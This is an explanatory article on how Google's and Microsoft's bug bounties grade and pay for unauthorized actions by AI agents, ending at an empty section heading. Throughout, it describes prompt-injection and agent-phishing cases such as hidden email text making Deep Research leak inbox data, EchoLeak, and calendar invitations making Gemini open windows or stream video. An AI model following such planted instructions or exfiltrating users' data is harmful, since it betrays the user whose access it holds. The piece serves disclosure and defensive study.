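# How AI bug bounties grade unauthorized actions by AI agents

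## How bug bounties grade reports, and where AI agents fit

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward program, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products under published rules. In 2023 the large AI developers began extending these programs to generative AI, and some of the reports they now receive concern AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that let it search a mailbox, open a web page or send a message. It works with its user's own access to those services. An unauthorized agent action occurs when an outsider makes the agent do something with that access that the user neither asked for nor approved. The company then has to decide whether this counts as a security flaw and how much to pay for the report.

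In June 2025, OpenAI received such a report about Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web or the user's inbox and writes up what it finds. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, three researchers at the security firm Radware showed that a stranger could steal data from an inbox by sending it one email. The email contained instructions in white text on a white background, which a person would not see but the model would read. When the owner of the inbox later asked for a summary of the day's mail, the agent read the stranger's message with the rest, looked up the owner's name and address in other emails and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the owner never has to open the message. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison,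 2026) describes a similar attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which stole the content of dozens of private emails, including financial, legal and medical ones.

Both are cases of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the instructions, usually to make it break its own rules (a "jailbreak"). The difference matters to a grader because a jailbreaker normally attacks their own session, while the victim of indirect injection is someone else.

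An attacker can sometimes get private data from an agent without hiding any instructions. *Phishing for Lobsters*, by the security firm Varonis, describes a test agent with a mailbox full of invented business data. A plain email from an outside Gmail address, signed by a supposed team lead named "Dan", asked the agent for access to a staging system, and the agent forwarded cloud keys and database passwords. Varonis calls this agent phishing and distinguishes it from prompt injection. For grading, the facts are the same in both cases: the attacker controlled an email, the agent sent out private data, and the mailbox owner lost control of it.

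### From submission to disclosure

Radware filed its report on June 18 through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies. OpenAI had a fix by early August and marked the report as resolved on September 3. Programs handle reports in much the same way. The researcher describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it, and explains the harm. A reviewer then triages the report, checking whether it is within the program's scope, whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and whether the steps work. Engineers at the software company GitLab follow a staff runbook, *HackerOne Process*, under which they set aside duplicates, out-of-scope reports and complaints about intended features before calculating a severity score for what remains.

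Google receives around 200 reports a week. When an engineer accepts a report, they file a bug with the product team, and a panel then votes on the reward, usually within two to three weeks. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the panel can still find that the report is out of scope or that the product is working as intended. After the product team writes a fix, a security engineer verifies it, and the report may become public.

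Scope, severity and payment are separate decisions. Scope determines whether the program takes this kind of report about this product, severity grades how bad the consequences are, and payment depends on what the company has decided to reward. Google also gives each incoming report a priority, with P1 near the top, but uses it only to sort the queue. A P1 report may earn nothing because the alarming behavior turns out to be a feature, and the panel may pay well for a P4. Bugcrowd has its own P1 to P5 scale, on which the number does rate the report. On the European platform Intigriti, a company can change a report's severity or bounty tier, and the platform asks it to explain either change to the researcher in a comment.

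Microsoft has changed which severity grades qualify for payment in its AI bounty program. BetaNews' *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards* (2023) reported that when the program opened in 2023, it paid only for flaws the company graded Critical or Important. Later rules make Moderate flaws eligible too. A flaw graded Moderate could earn nothing under the original rules but qualify for a reward under the later ones. A reward of zero is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a company thought a flaw harmless.

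### Scores, catalog numbers and closing statuses

Many programs take their severity grade from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that converts several judgments about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and those of 9.0 or higher are Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cautions in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The score describes how severe a flaw is and leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it.

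Two competent scorers can grade the same flaw differently. EchoLeak was a zero-click flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker extract data from a user's connected Microsoft services. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while the NVD scored it 7.5 (High), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both judged that the attack worked over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the user, which is worth 3.9 points in the CVSS formula. They disagreed about the damage. The NVD counted only a high loss of confidentiality, which added 3.6 points for a total of 7.5. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity (unauthorized change to data) and judged that the damage spread from the flawed component to others. Those two judgments raised the impact to 4.7 points and multiplied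 the sum by 1.08, and (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 comes to 9.3 after rounding.

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that lets users learn about and track specific vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw has to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. A CVE number carries no information about payment, and it doesn't necessarily mean that users have anything to install. GCVE's record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has the tag "Exclusively Hosted Service", and Microsoft repaired the flaw without any action by customers.

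Reports that do not end in a fix receive a closing status, and the vocabulary varies by platform.

- **Informative** is the term on the platform HackerOne for a report whose information is valid but requires no action. HackerOne's *Report States* adds that companies often use it to imply accepted risk, meaning that they know about the problem and have chosen to live with it. The researcher's reputation score stays where it was.
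- **Duplicate** means that someone has already reported the flaw or that the company knew of it. Under Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a duplicate takes on the status of the original report.
- **Not applicable**, on HackerOne, marks a report with no valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security consequence. It costs the researcher five reputation points, where a resolved report earns seven.
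- **Won't fix**, at Google, covers intended behavior and flaws whose impact is too small to act on. It also covers flaws that Google's own staff found first and are already working on, so the name can mislead.

Bugcrowd used to have a "won't fix" status for reports that were true but described a problem that was mitigated in some way or an accepted risk. Some of its statistics counted these reports as valid and others did not, so Bugcrowd renamed the status Informational and classed it as accepted. A company can therefore close a report as "informative" even if the researcher was right about what happened.

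A report's closing status also affects whether the public can see it. By default, under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a disclosure request if neither side objects, but this default does not cover reports closed as Informative or Not Applicable. Google publishes reports on its bounty site only if their status is Fixed. Reports published on these platforms therefore tend to be ones on which the company and researcher agreed, and disagreements tend to appear on researchers' own blogs.

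### Why agents strain the process

Bounty programs developed around flaws in code, where an engineer can find the faulty line, change it and check that the attack no longer works. Some agent flaws fit that pattern. The security firm Imperva found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on users' own machines, inserted the names of shared contacts into the model's prompt without marking them as untrusted, so a contact's name could contain commands. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenClaw's developers fixed this by moving such fields into a separate channel. Superhuman's leak also depended on a specific rule, which let the application load images from a Google address through which data could leave, and the company closed that route.

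The agent that believed "Dan" was also running on OpenClaw, but no patch exists for its mistake. The email arrived through the proper channel and the software handled it correctly, but the model misjudged whom to trust. David C traces the difficulty to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from the data they operate on, which lets programmers prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which data gets treated as a command. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. The catalog does not yet account for this difference. EchoLeak's CVE entry files it under a weakness class for software that fails to neutralize "special elements" in its input, but an injected sentence may contain only ordinary words.

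OpenAI's repairs to Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, are an example of fixing a flaw in the model itself. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the model further and strengthened the safeguards around it. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". When a bounty program marks such a report as resolved, it therefore means that the attack has become harder.

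Attacks on AI agents can be hard to reproduce. Varonis ran its phishing tests on two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.4. Both fell for the social pretexts, though OpenAI's model was more cautious about sending data to outside sites without confirmation. Stricter instructions, which told the agent to verify senders, made it block a fake gift-card page, but it still gave away credentials and a list of 247 invented customers. The result depended on the model, the configuration and the story in the email. Microsoft requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version of the product and asks researchers for the ID of the conversation in which it appeared. If the attack fails when a reviewer tries it, the cause may be a recent update or chance.

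Bugcrowd's rule for repeat reports is also hard to apply to AI models. If a resolved flaw can still be reproduced, Bugcrowd treats the fix as bypassed, and the new report is eligible for a reward. This makes sense for code. But if retraining has cut an attack's success rate from one in two to one in fifty, a patient researcher will eventually reproduce it, and it isn't clear that this counts as bypassing the fix.

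The agent's access causes a deeper problem that is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company whose customers paid to use a shared computer. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing file.

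Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its owner and its user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He rejected the obvious patch, checking for the billing file's name, because other files in the directory were sensitive too. Instead, he proposed using capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

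An email agent is a deputy of this kind. It holds the user's authority over the inbox and takes in text from strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he doubts that their version of the problem has a cure, as the classical version does. He does praise a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, Deep Research could not have searched the inbox on a stranger's instructions. It also could not easily have summarized the inbox, which is what the user wanted, because a summary requires reading strangers' mail and private mail together.

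A conventional bug bounty report shows an attacker getting past a barrier, such as reading a file without permission. That test doesn't work in the Radware case, because the user had connected the inbox and given the agent its access. The researchers noted that the traffic would look like sanctioned assistant activity from the outside. The reviewer has to judge what the user wanted, and whether the user or the company should have prevented anything beyond that. Researchers and companies have since disagreed on these questions, and some reports have ended as "expected behavior".

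### The first AI bounties

The earliest rules barely addressed how to grade unauthorized actions by AI agents. Microsoft's bounty already covered its search chatbot, Bing Chat, in April 2023, but the eligible flaws that WinBuzzer (2023) listed were standard web security flaws, such as SQL injection and authentication bypass. Microsoft (2023) announced a dedicated AI bounty on October 12, 2023, with awards of up to $15,000 and Bing's AI features as the first products in scope.

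Google followed two weeks later with Richardson and Hansen (2023), *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, which extended the company's existing program to attacks specific to generative AI and promised "a fresh look at how bugs should be categorized and reported". Google's scope table, issued that month, divided prompt attacks roughly by victim. Injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets were in scope. Jailbreaks in one's own session and issues that Google already knew about were out of scope. Read literally, the line about account changes would not have covered an attack like Radware's, which copied data without changing the inbox. A researcher would have had to rely on another line, such as the general one covering any behavior that met the program's ordinary standard for a security flaw.

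OpenAI also started a bounty in 2023, focused on security flaws in ChatGPT and its APIs, and Anthropic opened an invite-only one for model safety in 2024. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, criticizes such programs for concentrating on traditional security and often leaving out problems such as bias and misinformation. Companies have since rewritten their rules for agents. Google's reward table now has "rogue actions" at the top, and in Microsoft's severity table the grade can depend on whether the victim has to click. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, separately records whether a vendor has distinct severity ratings for AI flaws and whether it has distinct prices for them.

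## Google's reward table, with rogue actions at the top

On October 6, 2025, Google moved reports about AI products out of its program for abuse risks and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the change. Google uses "abuse risk" to mean a product feature that can do unexpected damage when misused. The new program lists rewards for both abuse risks and ordinary security flaws in one table. One panel reviews all the reports and pays the highest amount each qualifies for.

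The new table also changed how reports were graded. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which had applied to AI reports since 2023, the reward depended on impact and probability. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated medium on both earned $1,337 and one rated low on both received only a hall of fame credit. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice.

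The 2025 table sets the maximum reward by the kind of harm and the importance of the product, so researchers can now look up roughly what a finding is worth before they submit it. Because the table has no probability axis, an attack that works on almost anyone has the same maximum as one that needs luck. The panel decides any difference in reward between them and can pay less than the maximum.

### Eight kinds of harm, three tiers of product

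Google counts a flaw as an AI issue only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The researcher must verify the problem and describe a clear threat in plain language. Google then places it in one of eight categories, two for security (S1 and S2) and six for abuse (A1 to A6). The definitions below follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the amounts are the most Google pays, before bonuses, for a flaw in a flagship product.

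| Category | What the attack does | Flagship maximum |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code that other users see on a Google-branded site with no "user-generated content" warning, and that would make a convincing lure | $5,000 |
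| A2: Model theft | Extracts the complete, confidential parameters of a model | $5,000 |
| A3: Context manipulation | Persistently alters the victim's AI environment, for example what an assistant remembers | $5,000 |
| A4: Access control bypass | Gets past access controls to take data that is not sensitive enough for S2 | Under $5,000 |
| A5: Unauthorized product usage | Turns on server-side features without authorization | Under $5,000 |
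| A6: Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops an AI product from working for another user | Under $5,000 |

Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists phishing and model theft at $5,000. *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds context manipulation at the same amount.

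The flagship tier consists of the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the less central Workspace applications, and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a third tier, called "other".

A lower tier reduces some rewards much more than others. In standard products, Google pays up to $15,000 for a rogue action or a leak of sensitive data, but $100 for persistent denial of service, the lowest amount in the table. A leak of sensitive data from a product in the "other" tier can still earn $10,000, twice what Google offers for the theft of a complete model from a flagship product.

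### Is acting worse than leaking?

Google can pay a third more for reporting a rogue action than for reporting a leak in a flagship product, but the rewards are the same in a standard product. The table does not include a reason for this difference.

The number of users doesn't seem to explain why Google pays more for rogue actions in Gmail's tier than in Jules's, because it pays the same for a leak in both tiers. Far more people use Gmail, and an attack on it could reach more of them, but that would be just as good a reason to pay more for leaks from Gmail.

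A better explanation is what the agent can do. An assistant connected to someone's mail, calendar and home can cause more kinds of harm than one confined to a developer tool, whereas a leaked password is equally useful to a thief wherever it came from. This explanation fits the numbers, but not perfectly, because Jules writes software, and a malicious change to a company's code could do more damage than most changes to a calendar.

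A reasonable argument for ranking actions first is that an agent that will act for an attacker can usually be made to leak data too, since sending a message is an action. Some actions can also do harm beyond exposing data. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that Google's examples of qualifying attacks include an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. The argument against is that people can undo many actions. A victim can turn the lights back on or restore a meeting, but cannot recall an email that a stranger has read. To rule out trivial actions, Google requires "a clear security impact", and the panel decides how much an action has to matter.

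The two categories overlap. Another of Google's examples is an injection that makes the agent summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. This is plainly a leak, but it might also be a rogue action because the agent used the victim's account to send something. For a flagship product, the rewards for the two categories differ by $5,000, and the panel's policy of awarding the highest available amount favors the researcher. Radware's attack on Deep Research would be a leak in this table, which makes it easier to classify than it was under the 2023 rules.

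A similar boundary separates context manipulation from rogue actions. Planting a false memory in someone's assistant changes the state of their account, but the maximum reward is a quarter of that for a rogue action. The reward seems to be lower because a planted memory has not yet harmed anyone. If the researcher shows that the memory later makes the assistant unlock a door, the same weakness counts as a rogue action. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to demonstrate an attack's worst consequence before they report it.

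### From $20,000 to $30,000

Suppose a researcher shows that a stranger's email can make the Gemini app unlock the recipient's front door. This is a rogue action in a flagship-tier product, so the base reward is up to $20,000. Google then adjusts it with the multipliers for report quality and novelty that it uses in its main bounty program. In *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*, Miliani (2025) quotes Google as saying that one report can earn up to $30,000, so the multipliers can raise the top base reward by at most half.

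If the same factor applies elsewhere in the table, an outstanding report of a leak from Gmail would earn $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500, which is $2,500 more than Google would pay for a rogue action with an ordinary write-up. An outstanding report of a rogue action in Jules would also earn $22,500, and one of a planted memory in Gemini would earn $7,500. Because the award depends partly on the quality of the report, someone who knows only the final figure cannot tell which category the panel chose.

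### Which prompt injections qualify

News reports on the launch contradicted each other about whether the program covered prompt injection. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed it among the vulnerabilities in the program. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope.

Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, though both accounts treat it as a kind of harm. Google pays when hidden instructions in an email or a calendar event lead to one of the eight listed harms, as in the examples of the unlocked door and the stolen summary. It does not pay a researcher merely for getting a model to follow instructions it should have ignored, so jailbreaks remain excluded, as they were in 2023.

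Even the exclusion of direct injection seems to have limits. Model theft and unauthorized use of features harm Google, so neither requires another person to be the victim. Someone who extracted a model's confidential parameters by typing into a chat window would have used direct injection, but the result would still match the definition of model theft.

Google says it made these exclusions because a reward program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It asks people to report these issues through the feedback tools in each product, with the model, the context and other metadata. This is sensible for jailbreaks, because a user who coaxes a rude or false answer out of a chatbot has harmed nobody else, and engineers learn much more from a large collection of examples with context than from one such answer.

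That reason is weaker when an attacker chooses the content and someone else receives it. In the calendar study described below, an invitation made Google's assistant read abuse aloud to its user, including an invented medical diagnosis. This is a content problem in that the assistant only spoke. But like any security flaw, it had an attacker and a victim, and the victim might not know the invitation caused it. None of the eight categories clearly covers it.

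Calling alignment issues "content" can be wrong. An agent that deletes a user's files because it misjudged the task has taken an action. Google defines rogue actions as attacks, so the deletion doesn't count as one if no outsider prompted it. Google could defend this exclusion because bug bounties exist to find weaknesses an adversary could use. That would be a reason to handle such failures elsewhere, but it would not make them content. A feedback button also offers little to a researcher who needs weeks to work out when an agent goes wrong.

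### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

The best-known example of a rogue action at Google predates the category. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, which the researchers reported to Google's bounty program on February 22, 2025. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and the ability to send an invitation, email or shared document with instructions in its title.

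The victim then asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what events were coming up. Gemini read the attacker's title along with the real appointments, and carried out the instructions when the victim next made a routine remark. In different versions of the attack, it opened an apartment's windows, switched on the boiler, deleted a calendar event, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, or sent an email's subject line to an outside server. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts. The tests showed that the attacks worked on the live product, but did not measure how often anyone had tried them.

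Google had already put barriers between the parts of the assistant. A central model plans the work and calls separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Those agents cannot start one another, and each keeps its working context private. But the central model reads whatever the agents return, so text from the calendar could reach the one component with the authority to control the home. As with Hardy's compiler, the component that gave the order to open the windows was allowed to give it.

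The paper covers 14 scenarios, but not all of them are new demonstrations. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration, and they present phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks they had shown. They graded all 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. An attack's impact is its worst score on four scales: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack.

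Most of the attacks had the same likelihood scores. They needed an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine request from the user (2). These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The final ratings therefore differ almost entirely because of impact.

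The table sets some of these ratings beside the category that seems to fit under Google's later rules.

| Scenario | Rating by Nassi and colleagues | Likely Google category | Flagship maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | S1 | $20,000 |
| Leaking emails | Critical | S2 | $15,000 |
| Leaking meeting titles | Very High | S2 | $15,000 |
| Switching on the boiler | High | S1 | $20,000 |
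| Reading abuse aloud | High | None | None |
| Deleting a calendar event | Medium | S1, if the panel sees a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Planting disinformation in memory | Low | A3 | $5,000 |

Nassi and colleagues rank actions and leaks differently from Google. They rated the theft of emails well above the deletion of an event, which the user can easily put back, whereas Google's maximum reward could be higher for the deletion than for the theft. Even the open windows got the researchers' top rating, critical, only because of the privacy risk that somebody could photograph the resident through the window. They rated the danger of burglary severe, one step lower.

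Ten of the 14 scenarios (71 percent) rated High or above. The paper gives 73 percent, which matches 11 out of 15 and may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, once for each delivery method. The finding is fairly robust, since all ten would still rate High or above if one of the six likelihood scores were a point lower.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain after a set of defenses, but this estimate is much more fragile. They judged that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of specialized processors, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of work. The average of the six scores falls to 7 ÷ 6, about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and no scenario rates higher than Medium. One more point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the worst to High. The researchers also based the scores on their own judgment,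 without building the defenses and trying to break them.

Google asked for 90 days to respond and met the researchers in March 2025. In a statement printed with the paper, it described three main changes. Gemini now asks for the user's explicit approval before sensitive operations, such as controlling devices or working across applications. Google also improved its filtering of suspicious links and added a classifier to catch malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks, with many variations, to test the defenses. The company credited the researchers with helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", but it also called their scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against Google's own products.

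The approval step affects grading as well as safety. When Gemini opened the windows unasked, nobody could say the user had agreed. If an attacker now gets a user to approve a misleading request, Google can reply that the user gave permission. It has declined some reports on related grounds.

### List prices and money paid

Google paid more than $890,000 for reports of AI flaws in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. This was about 5 percent of the $17.1 million it paid across all its bounty programs. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million, cloud services for $3.5 million, and Android and Google devices for $2.9 million. The AI total would cover only 44 reports of rogue actions in flagship products at the full base reward.

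Nearly half of that sum may have come from one event. In April 2025, Google invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. A similar event for cloud products in June produced 130 reports and $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report. Both averages are rough because they count every report filed, and Google does not say how many earned nothing. The Tokyo event also took place before the new table existed, so it does not show how the panel applies the new rewards.

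The figures for the new program are better suited to that, but they are hard to reconcile. SecurityWeek attributes all $890,000 to the AI program, which opened only in October. heise online's *Google*, a German report on the same figures, gives $390,000 for the new program and $890,000 for all AI flaws over the year. The second version fits the dates better, but it implies that Google paid about $500,000 for AI flaws in 2025 outside the new program. When the program launched, Google put its AI rewards since 2023 at just over $430,000. Late payments or a different way of counting the Tokyo awards could explain the gap.

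According to heise online, the new program paid $390,000 in its first three months. That could be 13 rogue actions at the $30,000 maximum or hundreds of small awards. At least one known award was far below the maximum, with Google paying $1,337 for a report on Gemini CLI, its command-line agent.

In 2026 Google changed the terms of several related programs, partly because AI had made reports so easy to produce. It cut some rewards for Chrome flaws to a tenth of their former value and began phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions, SecurityWeek reported. In October it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program. Many of the automated submissions were invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). None of these announcements changed the AI reward table.

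Google raised some of its top rewards. Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, describes a new award for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in Google's cloud. The $250,000 award is 12.5 times the base reward for a rogue action in Gemini. Part of the difference must be scale, because control of cloud infrastructure could expose many customers at once, while a poisoned invitation harms one person. But Nassi and colleagues point out that repeating their attack takes almost no extra effort. The attacker only has to send the invitation to more people.

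## Microsoft's severity table, where clicks decide the grade

Google's panel identifies the kind of harm and looks up the reward for it. At Microsoft, the security response team first gives each report a severity, and the bounty program then uses that severity to set the reward. For AI products, the severity comes from a public table that Microsoft calls its AI "bug bar". For prompt injection, the severity depends mostly on whether the victim had to do anything.

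Microsoft defines prompt injection there as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", and lists three such impacts.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| The same | Click once or more | Important |
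| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | None given |

Radware's attack on Deep Research would be rated Critical under these rules, because the inbox's owner only asked for a summary of the day's mail. If the owner had also needed to click a link in the summary, the same theft would have been rated Important. The number of stolen emails and their contents would not affect the rating.

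Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced the AI categories in August 2023. It based severity on what happened to the manipulated response, and clicks were not a factor. A response that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Microsoft assigned a higher severity if other users saw the response or if it fed into decisions that affected them. This works for a chatbot, which does harm through what people read, but an agent with tools can do harm before anyone reads its response.

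### Influence without a grade

The missing grade in the last row is probably deliberate. Describing its defenses, Microsoft (2025) pointed out that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output. The company treats an injection as a vulnerability only when that influence leads to something like stolen data or an action the user did not intend. An email that merely makes Copilot write a slanted summary would not qualify. If the summary were hateful or deceptive, Microsoft might investigate it as a content issue, but it marks those only as "in scope" or "out of scope" and gives them no severity.

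Some influence lasts, though. Microsoft (2026) described web links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to remember a particular company as a source worth recommending. A person who clicks may get biased advice for as long as the memory lasts. No data leaves the account, and it is unclear whether saving a memory counts as a "privileged action". Google classifies this as context manipulation, with a maximum reward of $5,000.

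Microsoft found numerous attempts of this kind on the public web, aimed at several assistants. EchoLeak got the highest grade although there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. The difference is consistent, since severity leaves out how often people exploit a flaw, but the row without a grade covers something companies were already doing to real users.

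### One row for a sent email and a deleted database

In the first two rows, either stealing data or acting for the user is enough to qualify. An attack that makes an agent forward one message to a stranger therefore gets the same grade as one that makes it delete a company's customer database, if neither attack needs a click. The word "privileged" presumably rules out trivial actions, but Microsoft does not define it. The rows also don't account for whether the victim can undo the action or how many people it hurts.

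Elsewhere, in an account of its defenses, Microsoft discusses data theft and "unintended actions" separately, because data theft is a risk for assistants in general, while the possible actions depend on what a given application can do. Its examples of such actions include an assistant sending phishing links to colleagues from the user's account and an assistant running an attacker's commands with the user's permissions. The phishing links do little until a colleague falls for one, but the commands could compromise the whole computer immediately.

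Unlike the AI table, a full CVSS score also records the two harms separately, although they can lead to the same number. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists two Copilot flaws that scored 6.5, both requiring user action. One could expose data but not change it, and the other, which Microsoft calls a tampering vulnerability, could do the reverse.

Microsoft already has a finer scale for actions in another of its tables, the one for online services. That table covers cross-site request forgery, a web attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser is another confused deputy, with the user's authority and somebody else's instructions. Microsoft gives an example for each grade:

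- **Critical:** a highly privileged administrative action, such as resetting the credentials of any user of a cloud service
- **Important:** changing a user's email address and then taking over the account
- **Moderate:** a minor change, such as adding a personal note to the account

If a stranger's email tricked an agent into the same three actions without a click from the user, the first two would be Critical under the AI table. The third would be too, unless a reviewer decided that adding a note was not a privileged action.

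Microsoft also grades data theft unevenly. "Input extraction", a separate entry in the AI table, means getting a model to reveal what another user typed. It is Important at most, even if the text is highly confidential and nobody has to click. Stealing the same text by zero-click prompt injection is Critical, so the grade can depend more on the technique than on what was stolen.

Still, one advantage of a single broad row is that a researcher who has shown control over an agent doesn't need to destroy anything to get the top grade, whereas Google's table gives researchers a reason to demonstrate the worst consequence they can find. But the single row gives the same grade to control over an agent that can only send email and control over one that can also delete files, which is worth much more to an attacker.

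Microsoft leaves itself some room to correct for this. It calls the rows guidelines and says it also considers "the ease of exploitation", without giving a scale or a weight. The rows already account for clicks, which are one part of ease. The other parts presumably include how reliably the attack works and what the attacker must know or have beforehand. A reviewer could use these to raise or lower a report's grade. This may be how a prompt injection gets graded Moderate, since the bounty program has a price for that grade but none of the three rows produces it.

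### From grade to payment

The current terms of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on October 20, 2026, offer $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. Microsoft raised the awards in November 2024. In February 2025, it made Moderate flaws eligible for up to $5,000, added the online-services table alongside the AI one, and expanded the program to cover Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, 2025).

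The award depends on the type of flaw as well as its severity. These are the types most relevant to agents, with the amounts for a complete report.

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL or command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

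Flaws graded Low earn nothing. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the amount shown.

In the last row, the award drops by half if the victim has to click. An incomplete write-up lowers it far more, to $800 for a Critical prompt injection, which is less than a complete report of a Moderate one earns.

The vulnerability type can also affect the award more than whether the attack needs a click. Suppose a planted instruction makes Copilot send a user's messages to a stranger. The method is inference manipulation and the result is information disclosure, but Microsoft's public notices about such attacks also use the term "command injection". A Critical report could be worth $8,000, $12,000 or $20,000 depending on which of these types applies. A one-click attack classed as command injection ($10,000) would earn more than a zero-click attack classed only as inference manipulation ($8,000). Microsoft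 pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, which favors researchers, as Google's similar policy does, but Microsoft decides which types apply.

These terms cover only products that researchers can test with a personal account. They exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, which can search a company's mail and files, so a flaw in it could do more harm. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for it from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. It paid for Critical and Important flaws but not Moderate ones. The top awards for inference manipulation were the same $8,000 and $4,000, but the event paid more for weak reports, which earned at least a quarter of those sums. Reports outside a specific program may qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

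### EchoLeak, with and without a click

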